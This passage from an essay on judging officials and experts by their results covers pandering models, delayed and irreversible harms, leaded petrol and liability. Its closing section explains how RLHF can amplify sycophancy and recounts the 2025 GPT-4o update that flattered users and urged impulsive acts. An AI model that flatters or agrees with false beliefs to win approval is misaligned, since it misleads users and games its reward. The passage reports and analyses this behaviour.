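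Ferejohn's solution is for citizens to judge the official by how the whole city has fared. This is awkward for the user argument, which compares the citizen to a guest judging the food on his own plate. A citizen knows from experience whether his own street is safe, but he needs statistics or other people's reports to judge the rest of the city.

### Doing what is popular

The official in Ferejohn's model decides only how hard to work. An expert official must also choose between policies, and may know that the one voters want is wrong. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied this choice in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). An official panders when he carries out a policy that voters believe is good for them even though he knows another would be better, as Snyder (2011) explains in an article for Stanford's business school.

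Reasonable voters can cause this. In a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, voters keep an official who made the popular choice unless it proves wrong, but keep one who made an unpopular choice only if it proves right. This makes sense if they start out thinking the popular policy is probably better.

Suppose voters want a flood wall, but engineers have convinced the mayor that dredging the river has an 80 percent chance of working better. The mayor cares only about re-election, and there is a 50 percent chance that the result will be known before the vote. If he builds the wall, he loses his job only if the result is known by then and the wall was a mistake. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent, so he has a 60 percent chance of keeping his job. If he dredges, he keeps it only if the result is known by then and dredging was the better choice. The chance of that is only 40 percent,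 so he builds the wall.

If the result has a 75 percent chance of showing in time, the figures are reversed, and he dredges. He switches to dredging once that chance passes 62.5 percent. A mayor who was certain about the dredging would need only a little more than 50 percent. So the engineers' advice benefits the city only if voters are likely to learn in time whether the advice was good.

Snyder's example is Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election in 1950. Warren proposed a law requiring state employees to swear they were not Communists, seven months after he denounced a similar oath for university teachers. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law would probably be ineffective and violated the spirit of the First Amendment. This looks like pandering, but the Korean War had begun between the denunciation and the proposal, and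 politicians' memoirs are not always reliable about their past beliefs.

Ashworth and Shotts found that better reporting usually reduces pandering. But reporters make mistakes, and an official who fears that they will wrongly condemn an unpopular policy may choose a popular one instead. He may be more willing to choose the unpopular policy if the press criticises only obvious failures. Auditors who advise voters could have the same effects, so an audit that is often wrong may be worse than none.

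Canes-Wrone and Shotts also looked for pandering in 235 budget proposals that American presidents made between 1972 and 1999. Newswise reports that presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the theory, since a president who is far ahead can lose some votes and still win, and one who is far behind may lose even if he takes the popular position. But the finding doesn't show whether presidents were right to defy public opinion.

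### When should voters be unable to remove an official?

If the prospect of re-election can make officials choose worse policies, it may be better to let some of them decide without facing voters. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares three ways to make a decision: the public decides for itself, leaves it to a "politician" who must stand for re-election, or leaves it to a "judge" whom it can't remove. The term "judge" also covers appointed officials with secure jobs.

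In their model, somebody makes two decisions, one before an election and one after it. Each decision is between a popular option, which the public thinks is probably right, and an unpopular one. Officials know which is right. Most share the public's aims, but some want the opposite, and the public can't tell which ones. Every official wants to stay in office and to have a legacy, meaning the satisfaction of having personally made the choice she prefers.

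The table shows how many of the two decisions turn out right on average if 70 percent of officials share the public's aims.

| Who decides | Popular option right 60% of the time | Popular option right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| A judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A politician who mostly wants office, if results never show in time | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| A politician who mostly wants a legacy, if results never show in time | 1.44 | 1.53 |
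| A politician who mostly wants office, if results are likely to show in time | 1.70 | 1.70 |

If results never show before voters decide whether to re-elect her, a politician who mostly wants office makes the popular choice first and then, with no more elections to face, does what she prefers. Her first decision is the one the public would have made and her second is the one a judge would have made, so either the public or a judge would always have done better by making both. A politician who cares more about her legacy follows her own view both times, and voters replace her if she makes the unpopular choice. They lose some good officials this way, but officials whose aims differ from the public's are more likely to be replaced than those who share them, because the unpopular option is usually the wrong one.

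When the results of a choice are likely to show before the next election, even a politician who doesn't share the public's aims chooses correctly, because she wants to keep her job. How likely they must be to show depends on how much she wants to keep it. Suppose staying in office matters twice as much to her as making the choice she prefers. If the chance that results will show in time is at least one half, she always chooses correctly. If it is below a quarter, every politician may do what is popular. In between, politicians who share the public's aims act on them, and the others sometimes do the right thing to save their jobs. Ambition therefore improves politicians' choices when voters learn the results quickly, but makes them worse when voters learn slowly.

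Maskin and Tirole give three reasons for leaving a decision to judges: results are slow to appear, the public knows little about the question, and finding the answer is expensive. Suppose an official values making the right choice at 10, and there is a 40 percent chance that the popular option is wrong. Research changes her decision only if the popular option is wrong, so a judge will spend up to 0.4 × 10 = 4 on research. A politician who would lose a second term worth 5 by acting on what she learned will spend only up to 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2.

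They also favour judges when a majority is likely to seriously harm a minority, since politicians depend on the majority's votes. But they would give judges narrower powers than politicians, because a politician's decisions at least help voters decide whether to keep her.

None of this quite supports Aristotle's objector, who wanted doctors to answer to other doctors, because the judge in Maskin and Tirole's model answers to nobody. She is also no wiser or more honest than the politician, since both come from the same pool of candidates. Her only advantage is that she has no reason to pander, and if most candidates had aims that differed from the public's, her independence would do more harm than good.

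Maskin and Tirole also see a use for independent bodies that evaluate politicians' work, such as the American government's audit office. These bodies make it more likely that voters will learn the results in time to vote on them. The evaluators probably shouldn't face election, because they might then tell voters what voters want to hear.

### Watching the cook

A guest who can't judge a dinner might ask to watch the cook at work. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that watching an expert work can make the results worse, even if the expert is honest and works hard.

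A hypothetical fund manager must decide whether to buy a share that is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all managers are able. An able manager recognises every share that is about to rise, but when a share is about to fall, he can only guess. The other managers always guess. Nobody, including the manager himself, knows whether he is able, and he wants investors to think he is.

If investors see only whether a manager was right, he does best to follow his own judgment. Managers who do so are right 62.5 percent of the time. A correct decision raises investors' estimate of the chance that a manager is able from 50 to 60 percent, and a mistake lowers it to 40 percent.

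If investors also see what the manager decided, passing up a share that then rises proves that he isn't able, because an able manager would have recognised it. Buying a share that falls doesn't show whether he is able. So he buys every share and is right only half the time, and investors can't judge his ability.

The trouble arises because one decision looks much cleverer than the other. If able managers also recognised at least three-quarters of the shares that were about to fall, managers would follow their own judgment even when investors were watching, and investors would learn more by watching them.

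Prat cites a finding by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explained their strategies to professional clients, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The result is consistent with Prat's theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that might explain it. Fox finds in *Government transparency and policymaking* that publicity can also distort lawmakers' choices when voters worry that the lawmakers are ideologues.

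This is one of the better arguments for judging only results, since it makes citizens' lack of expertise an advantage. But it doesn't count against the Athenian practice of checking officials' accounts, because a search for stolen money doesn't tempt an honest official to ignore what he knows. Prat also thinks watching decisions does the most damage before their consequences are visible. Citizens can read a health reform on the day it passes, but its effects take years to appear. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, lets citizens see the working papers behind a decision only after the government has carried it out.

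*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that citizens can be worse off when they see the consequences of an official's decision, if one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a hurricane will hit a town. A needless evacuation does 1 unit of harm, and failing to evacuate before a hurricane does 10. The official should evacuate the town, since the expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, against 0.2 × 10 = 2 for staying. But if people judge his expertise by how often he is right, he will tell them to stay, because he will be right four times out of five. The remedy is to judge him by the damage instead of his record of predictions, though people may find this hard after three false alarms.

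### Work that nobody measures

Officials usually have more than one task, and citizens notice some results more than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that if an employer rewards an agent only for the work it can measure, the agent takes time away from the work it can't. In their best-known example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

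Suppose a city engineer has eight hours to divide between filling potholes and inspecting bridges, and *t* hours on either task are worth √*t* to the city. Spending four hours on each is worth 2 + 2 = 4, while spending all eight on potholes is worth only about 2.8. Drivers notice potholes but can't tell whether anyone has inspected a bridge, so an engineer who depends on their approval will probably spend too much of the day on potholes. An engineer on a flat wage who doesn't mind which job he does has no reason to refuse an equal split.

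The drivers are right about the potholes, but their verdict does harm because it covers only part of the official's job. The user argument therefore has a problem even when users judge everything they experience correctly, and the problem gets worse the harder they press the official. A city can reduce the problem by giving the two tasks to different people, so that drivers judge whoever fills the potholes and another engineer checks the bridge inspector's work.

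### Do real officials respond in these ways?

Elections seem to discipline officials. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used Brazil's randomly assigned audits to compare first-term mayors, who could seek re-election, with second-term mayors, who could not. The first-term mayors misappropriated 27 percent less money. The comparison isn't perfect, because second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, but it supports Ferejohn's idea that officials behave better when they have a job to lose.

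Elections also affect criminal sentencing, which many people would rather keep away from voters. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon examined 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, where trial judges periodically face the voters, and found that judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. They attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly a month to six weeks per case. They reasoned that voters are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too short than one that was too long, because a released prisoner may commit another crime, but nobody can see that a prisoner still in jail would have committed none.

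Maskin and Tirole cite two studies that compare elected with appointed officials. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that households paid less for electricity in American states that elected their utility regulators. Besley and Abigail Payne found that workers filed more discrimination charges in states where judges faced re-election, and the fewest where judges served for life. Besley and Payne attributed the difference to elected judges' incentives, not to differences in who became a judge.

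These studies show that officials respond to voters, but it is harder to tell whether they are pandering. Lower electricity prices might mean that elected regulators stood up to the companies, or that they pleased customers now while leaving less money for future power stations. Longer sentences before an election might be unjust, or they might correct for judges being too lenient the rest of the time. Telling pandering from good service requires knowing which decision was right, and people usually disagree about that.

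### What the voters in the models know

The voters in these models may know little about policy, but they reason well. In Maskin and Tirole's model, they know how likely the popular option is to be right and how many officials share their aims. Most importantly, when they see a result, they know for certain whether the decision was right. Real voters may see a result and still blame the wrong person or look only at the last six months. An official isn't rewarded for being right if voters misread the result, so his incentive depends on the chance that they will both see it and understand it. That makes pandering more tempting than it is in the models.

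The models also assume that voters are equally likely to learn the truth whichever policy the official chooses. This is often false when the right decision prevents a disaster. If Nicias had withdrawn from Syracuse in time, the Athenians would have seen a failed siege and an army that came home, and he could not have defended himself by showing them the destruction he had prevented.

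## What happens when consequences come late or cannot be undone?

Users may judge a result accurately but too late for their verdict to be of much use. Aristotle's dinner guest knows by the end of the evening whether the meal was good, but many results of government take much longer to appear. A pension scheme may look healthy for thirty years before the money runs out, and a child who breathes polluted air may show no effects until she starts school.

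### Four ways to be too late

A late verdict can fail for four separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A ruler may have left office by the time the results of his decisions appear. An Athenian official faced an audit soon after his year ended, so a court could still fine him, but the jurors could judge only what his work had done by then. If a sea wall he had built too cheaply collapsed ten years later, he might be dead. The citizens could rebuild the wall, but the threat of a sanction would not have made him build it properly.

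The people who judge a decision may not be the people it harms. A city that borrows money for festivals pleases the citizens who attend them and leaves the debt to their children. Similarly, a dinner guest whose grandson will get the bill can be right about the food and still leave the cost out of his verdict.

When consequences come late, people may no longer be able to trace the cause. If a district is less healthy than its neighbours forty years after a decision about a tannery, few people may remember the decision, and nobody may be able to tell whether to blame it, the water, or the work. Tracing the cause is already hard after one year, and it gets harder as other causes accumulate and records disappear.

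Finally, the damage may be irreversible, even if everyone knows who caused it. In 427 BC, when the Athenians changed their minds about killing the men of Mytilene, a ship carrying the order had already left. Thucydides says the crew of a second ship, sent to cancel the order, ate at their oars and slept in turns. They arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the first order, in time to stop him. The Athenians also repented of condemning the generals of Arginusae, but only after executing them.

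A grant of power can be just as hard to take back. In 404 BC, after Sparta had defeated Athens, the Assembly voted to let thirty men draw up new laws. The Thirty put off writing the laws, disarmed most of the citizens and, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, killed at least 1,500 people. The Athenians could see how the decision had turned out, but they no longer had a court that could try the Thirty, and removing them took a civil war. The settlement of 403 offered even the Thirty an amnesty if they would submit to an audit, but the democrats could demand one only because they had won. People who gave irrevocable control to an AI system might not get a similar chance.

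### What does a year's delay cost?

Suppose a city is considering a ten-year policy. There is an 80 percent chance it is good and gains the city 10 a year, and a 20 percent chance it is bad and loses 50 a year. If it is bad, the citizens discover this after *d* years and withdraw it. A good policy gains 100 in total and a bad one loses 50*d*, so the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50*d* = 80 − 10*d*.

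| Years before a bad policy ends | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 10 (no withdrawal possible) | −20 |

The policy loses an average of 2 a year, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. A city that had to keep it for all ten years should therefore refuse it and gain nothing. But the policy is well worth trying if the citizens can recognise a bad one within a year and drop it. Their prompt judgment raises the city's average gain over the ten years from 0 to 70, even if they know nothing about how the policy works.

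Each of the four failures changes this calculation differently. If the ruler has left, his successor can still withdraw the policy, perhaps more readily because he didn't propose it. But rulers who expect to be gone may propose policies less carefully. If the chance of a bad policy rises from 20 to 40 percent, the expected value becomes 60 − 20*d*, which reaches zero when *d* is three years instead of eight. If the losses fall on outsiders, the citizens may see no reason to withdraw the policy at all. If the cause is obscure, *d* gets longer. And if nobody can undo the policy, *d* is ten however soon the citizens learn that the policy is bad.

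### Paying before the flood or after it

A government can spend money on levees and drains before a flood or on helping the victims afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested which kind of spending American voters reward. They compared votes in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there in the three years before each election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

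The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. An increase in a county's relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error for the four-year estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Governments probably start with the most useful projects, though, so further spending may achieve less.

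Healy and Malhotra's own tests give little support to the idea that delay explains voters' indifference to preparedness spending. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, although even a finished levee has no visible effect until the river rises. They also responded to spending in the last year much as they did to spending over three years. Who got the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits.

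Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, replied that election results can't show what people think of spending they have never heard of. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. People also rated imaginary governors standing for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.

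People may describe themselves in surveys as more prudent than they are, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and 82 percent passed, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. For example, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina.

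The two sets of findings are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom notice it. They can learn what the government has done or wants to do from a survey question or a ballot paper, but in an ordinary election they have to find out for themselves. Later experiments mostly fit this explanation. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), Americans who read about a fictional community facing a flood did not support relief more than prevention. In rural Malawi, people did favour candidates who had provided relief, according to Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*. Hartmann argues that they did so because they expected preparedness policies to work less well.

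Politicians may misjudge voters too. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that American state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Nicholas Short, a co-author, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention, now that federal cuts have left states and cities with more of the cost. This is good advice for officials who can get voters to notice the work, but it is riskier when the work, such as better drains, succeeds without anyone thinking about it.

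Politicians may get little credit for a measure that comes late, even if people notice it. California temporarily banned insurers from dropping homeowners in areas at risk of wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that the bans did not help incumbents overall, though they brought modest gains where insurance had been disrupted less beforehand. Homeowners who had already seen neighbours lose their cover may have thought the help inadequate.

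### Do voters care what happens in forty years?

People can discount a distant benefit because they care less about the future or because they doubt that the benefit will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, describe an experiment that tried to separate these reasons. They asked Americans about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid much larger changes later. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among people who read that the pension crisis would otherwise come in five years than among those who read that it would come in forty.

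Doubt seemed to explain most of the difference. When Jacobs and Matthews assured people that the reform was a simple matter of bookkeeping, the timing mattered much less. It mattered only to people with little trust in government. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes if the money went into a fund legally reserved for a specific purpose. They were also more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project.

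These doubts are reasonable. A citizen who pays today can't vote against the politician who made the promise if it fails in forty years, and the politician knows this. That gives the politician less reason to keep the promise and the citizen less reason to believe it.

People seem to care about results they won't live to see. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of policies that would save lives. They preferred policies that worked sooner. Among people aged 55 and over, a policy was 19 percentage points less likely to be chosen if it paid off in 50 years instead of 10. But support did not drop sharply at the point where respondents could expect to be dead, and they much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 in their own lifetimes. Respondents paid nothing and knew exactly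 how many lives each policy would save, so real taxpayers might be less generous.

People may also underestimate how far ahead others want the government to look. Good Good Good's *New study* reports on a 2026 survey in which Americans said the government should consider people living about 17 generations from now, but guessed that other Americans would say about 13.

But people can care about future generations without being able to judge a policy as its users. The users of a nuclear waste store in the year 2400 can't tell us now whether it leaks. People who decide on their behalf have to rely on forecasts, so they are more like Plato's untrained guest before the banquet than Aristotle's guest after it.

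Governments sometimes ask voters to pay now for distant results. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, describes three obstacles. Voters may punish a government for the immediate cost because they don't follow policy closely enough to notice what it is for. Officials may not be able to predict the benefits confidently enough. Organised groups may find it easier to take money from one another than to invest together. Governments are more likely to invest when they feel secure about re-election, trust their forecasts and can stop groups from passing the cost to others.

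Jacobs studied pension reforms in four countries, including Canada's in 1998. Canada raised contributions from about 6 percent of covered earnings in 1997 to 9.9 percent by 2003, to pay for pensions that many contributors would not draw for decades. Voters had many other concerns in the 2000 election, but the visible cost and distant benefit of the reform evidently didn't stop them from reelecting the governing Liberals.

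### Lead in petrol, 1923 to 1996

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, began to sell leaded petrol in February 1923. In October 1924 five men who worked with the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning after suffering hallucinations and convulsions. The additive's makers suspended sales the following May while a committee set up by the US Surgeon General investigated.

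The committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio and reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use over a longer time might cause diseases that such a short study could not detect, and it urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed that year, but the government did not continue the investigation. For the next forty years, companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the research on its safety.

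Anyone could judge a result like the refinery deaths, because the men fell ill quickly and everyone knew what they had been handling. The later harm was harder to judge. Drivers could tell their engines ran better on leaded petrol, but nobody could tell by looking at a child whether the exhaust had made her slower to learn.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in children's milk teeth and found that children with more lead did worse on intelligence tests. By then the Environmental Protection Agency had issued limits on lead in petrol, in 1973, and most new cars since 1975 had needed unleaded petrol, largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned their exhaust. So the use of lead began to fall partly for a reason unrelated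 to children's health. The agency cut the permitted amount by about nine-tenths in 1985–86, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

All four failures occurred in this case. Midgley died in 1944. The children who breathed the exhaust had not bought the petrol and could not vote. Lead also came from paint and water pipes, so a parent could hardly trace one child's difficulties to traffic. The ban did not repair the damage. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. That is about 2.6 points a person, a large loss for a country but too small to notice in one child.

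The eventual sanction was mainly against the product. In 2010 Innospec, a company that still made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing foreign officials who bought it. The company was not charged over the lead itself.

Some experts, including the physiologist Yandell Henderson, warned against leaded petrol in 1925, but others assured the public for decades that it was safe. The case therefore doesn't show that users should have left the matter to experts. The public lacked the evidence, and no independent body had a duty to collect it.

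### Mistakes one can survive

A city can learn from results only if it survives them. In the withdrawal example, the city loses 50 if a bad policy ends after a year. If it could survive a loss of no more than 40, it would face a 20 percent chance of ruin, and the average gain of 70 would be a poor reason to take that risk.

Even a survivable loss deserves extra caution if nobody can reverse it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). An irreversible choice prevents people from using what they learn later, and an ordinary comparison of average outcomes leaves this disadvantage out. The disadvantage exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

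Suppose a city can fill in a marsh to build a harbour worth 10 in this decade and 10 in the next. The marsh is worth 6 in this decade. In the next, it will be worth 24 if it turns out to protect the city from floods and nothing if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the city has to decide now, it compares 20 for the harbour with 6 + 12 = 18 for the marsh, and builds the harbour.

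But if the city can wait ten years and learn what the marsh is worth, it will keep the marsh if it is worth 24 and build on it if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth 6 + (0.5 × 24) + (0.5 × 10) = 23, which is more than the harbour. Being able to choose later adds 5 to the value of the marsh, but only if the city learns something in the meantime. This gives citizens a reason to prefer a policy they can later judge and undo, even when a permanent one looks slightly better in advance.

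In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case of disasters that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He wrote of these, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." The user argument cannot help here, because either nobody would be left to judge the result or nobody could act on the verdict. A long record of safety is also less reassuring than it seems, because only survivors can look back on one.

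Doing nothing can also cause permanent losses, so it is not always the cautious choice. A city that puts off building a flood wall may lose its old quarter for good. In the marsh example, suppose a rival port will take all the trade unless the city builds now. Waiting then means giving up the harbour permanently, so the city is back to comparing 20 with 18 and should build. A city that wants to keep its options open should prefer whichever choice leaves the other available, and sometimes that means acting.

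Robert Pindyck made a similar point about environmental policy in 2000. Damage to nature may be permanent, which is a reason to act early, but money spent preventing it may also be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait. Bostrom's own list of existential risks includes a permanent halt to technological progress. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that forbids anything not yet proved safe gives up the knowledge and wealth it needs to cope with dangers it didn't foresee. His argument is persuasive for risks that do a little harm at a time, but much less so for a risk that would destroy everything at once.

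A ban on the lead additive in 1926 would have had real drawbacks, and the additive's defenders argued that it would save oil. But the government could have lifted a ban at any time, whereas it could not remove lead from children who had already breathed it.

### Early warnings and small trials

If the final result comes too late, citizens can look for an earlier sign of it. In the withdrawal example, suppose a warning sign appears after one year for 90 percent of bad policies and 25 percent of good ones. If the city withdraws every policy that shows the sign, the expected value is 43, compared with 30 if it waits five years for certain proof. Acting on an unreliable early sign can therefore be better than waiting for proof.

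The level of lead in people's blood was such a sign. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average level in Americans had fallen by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. People could see this improvement without waiting for the children's exam results. But an early sign is useful only while it continues to predict what people care about, and an official whose job depends on it may find ways to improve only the sign, like a professor who teaches to the calculus exam.

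Someone also has to collect these signs. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of proposals for long-term government recommends research institutes inside government to estimate the distant effects of policies and make them vivid. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues discuss independent advisory and oversight bodies in a report for International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy. Such a body gives voters a forecast while the responsible official is still in office. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for instance, publishes fifty-year projections of the national debt.

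In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from that office. Investors became alarmed within days, and the prime minister resigned the following month. The episode suggests that people notice when an independent forecast is missing, although investors reacted before voters could.

Forecasters' claims about the distant future are as hard to judge as anyone else's, because nobody can check a fifty-year projection for fifty years. Citizens can check forecasters' shorter-term predictions, which are some guide to their skill. Maskin and Tirole thought slow results were a reason to give decisions to officials whom voters can't remove. An advisory body is a milder solution, since it leaves the decision with politicians whom voters can still remove.

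A city could also try the policy in one-tenth of its districts for five years and adopt it everywhere only if it proves good. The expected value is then 39, compared with 30 if the city adopts the policy everywhere at once and takes five years to recognise a bad policy. The trial gives up some of the gains from a good policy but avoids most of the losses from a bad one. It works only if the harm can be detected on a small scale. The 252 men in Ohio were in effect a small trial of leaded petrol, and that trial could not show what would happen when every street was full of cars.

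Another drawback of reversible policies is that people may not trust them. Citizens in Jacobs and Matthews's experiments wanted assurance that later politicians would keep the promise. In the experiments reported in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez, 2025), people widely supported a mechanism that committed later generations to keep cooperating, even though it had a cost. But if later generations can't escape a commitment, they can't correct it either. A reasonable compromise is to commit the money and leave the method open, as when a law reserves a tax for flood defence but lets engineers decide every few years what to build.

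### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability is meant to make people pay for the harm they cause, however long it takes to appear. The legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability is outcome-based accountability, while safety rules are process-based because they require precautions whether or not anyone is harmed.

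Liability has two advantages over rules. A factory owner usually knows more about the dangers of his factory than a regulator does, so it makes sense to let him choose the precautions and pay if he chooses badly. Courts also need to act only when something goes wrong. But liability works worse than rules if the owner couldn't afford to pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

Suppose an owner can spend 30 on a precaution that removes a 10 percent chance of doing 1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 100, so the precaution is worth taking, and an owner who would have to pay in full will take it. But if he owns only 100, he can lose at most 100, so his expected loss is 10 and he will skip the precaution. An owner rich enough to pay the full 1,000 will also skip it if his victims have only a one in four chance of proving their case, because his expected loss is then 25.

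Shavell writes that people who cause harm may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing, because it takes years to appear, or because its cause is hard to prove. All three were true of leaded petrol. Requiring the owner to buy insurance or leave a deposit before he starts helps if he might go bankrupt or disappear, but not if nobody can show that he was responsible.

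The argument applies even more strongly to rulers. A ruler who risks a war or a famine can lose no more than his office, his property and his life. The Athenians were willing to take all three, but even that penalty is far less than the harm he might do. For the largest risks, citizens therefore need rules about what an official may do, as well as a promise to judge him afterwards.

Rules also have a weakness, because somebody has to know which ones to make. Shavell thought society should generally use both rules and lawsuits, since regulators overlook some dangers and courts never hear about others. In 1926 a rule against leaded petrol would have had to rest on the committee's suspicion of diseases it had not yet seen.

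## What do users' ratings of AI systems reward?

It may take decades to judge a fuel additive, but people judge an AI assistant's answer within seconds of reading it. Companies collect these judgments and use them to train the assistant, much as a cook might adjust recipes after seeing how guests react. This should improve the answers if users can tell good ones from bad, but if users can tell only which answers please them, the assistant will become like Plato's cook, who served children what they enjoyed rather than what was good for them.

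### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of writing how to continue a text. Developers first train it to imitate good answers. They then show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People can't rate every answer the assistant gives during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. They then adjust the assistant to give answers with higher predicted approval. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

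AI assistants are known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users who are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference among raters can make an assistant strongly sycophantic. Developers commonly train reward models on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's reward minus B's. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with him to one that corrects him. Then *d* is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

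Developers also choose how hard to push the assistant towards high rewards. If β is the strength of this push, training ideally multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β*d*), which is 1.5^β in this example.

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% |

The raters split 60 to 40 in every row, yet under strong training the first assistant nearly always agrees with the falsehood. The second assistant, which rarely agreed with it at first, changes more slowly. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agreement often earned a higher reward than correction, and the difference in reward predicted which way the assistant's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

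By 2026 developers also use other signals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that training now often includes artificial examples that follow written principles for how the assistant should behave, though human feedback still plays a central role. Developers also have language models judge answers in place of people. When an answer is plainly right or wrong, developers can check it automatically, by running tests on a program or putting a proof through a proof checker. No such check exists for advice about a marriage, so ratings matter most in the conversations where it is hardest to say what a good answer would be.

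### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra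 reward. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

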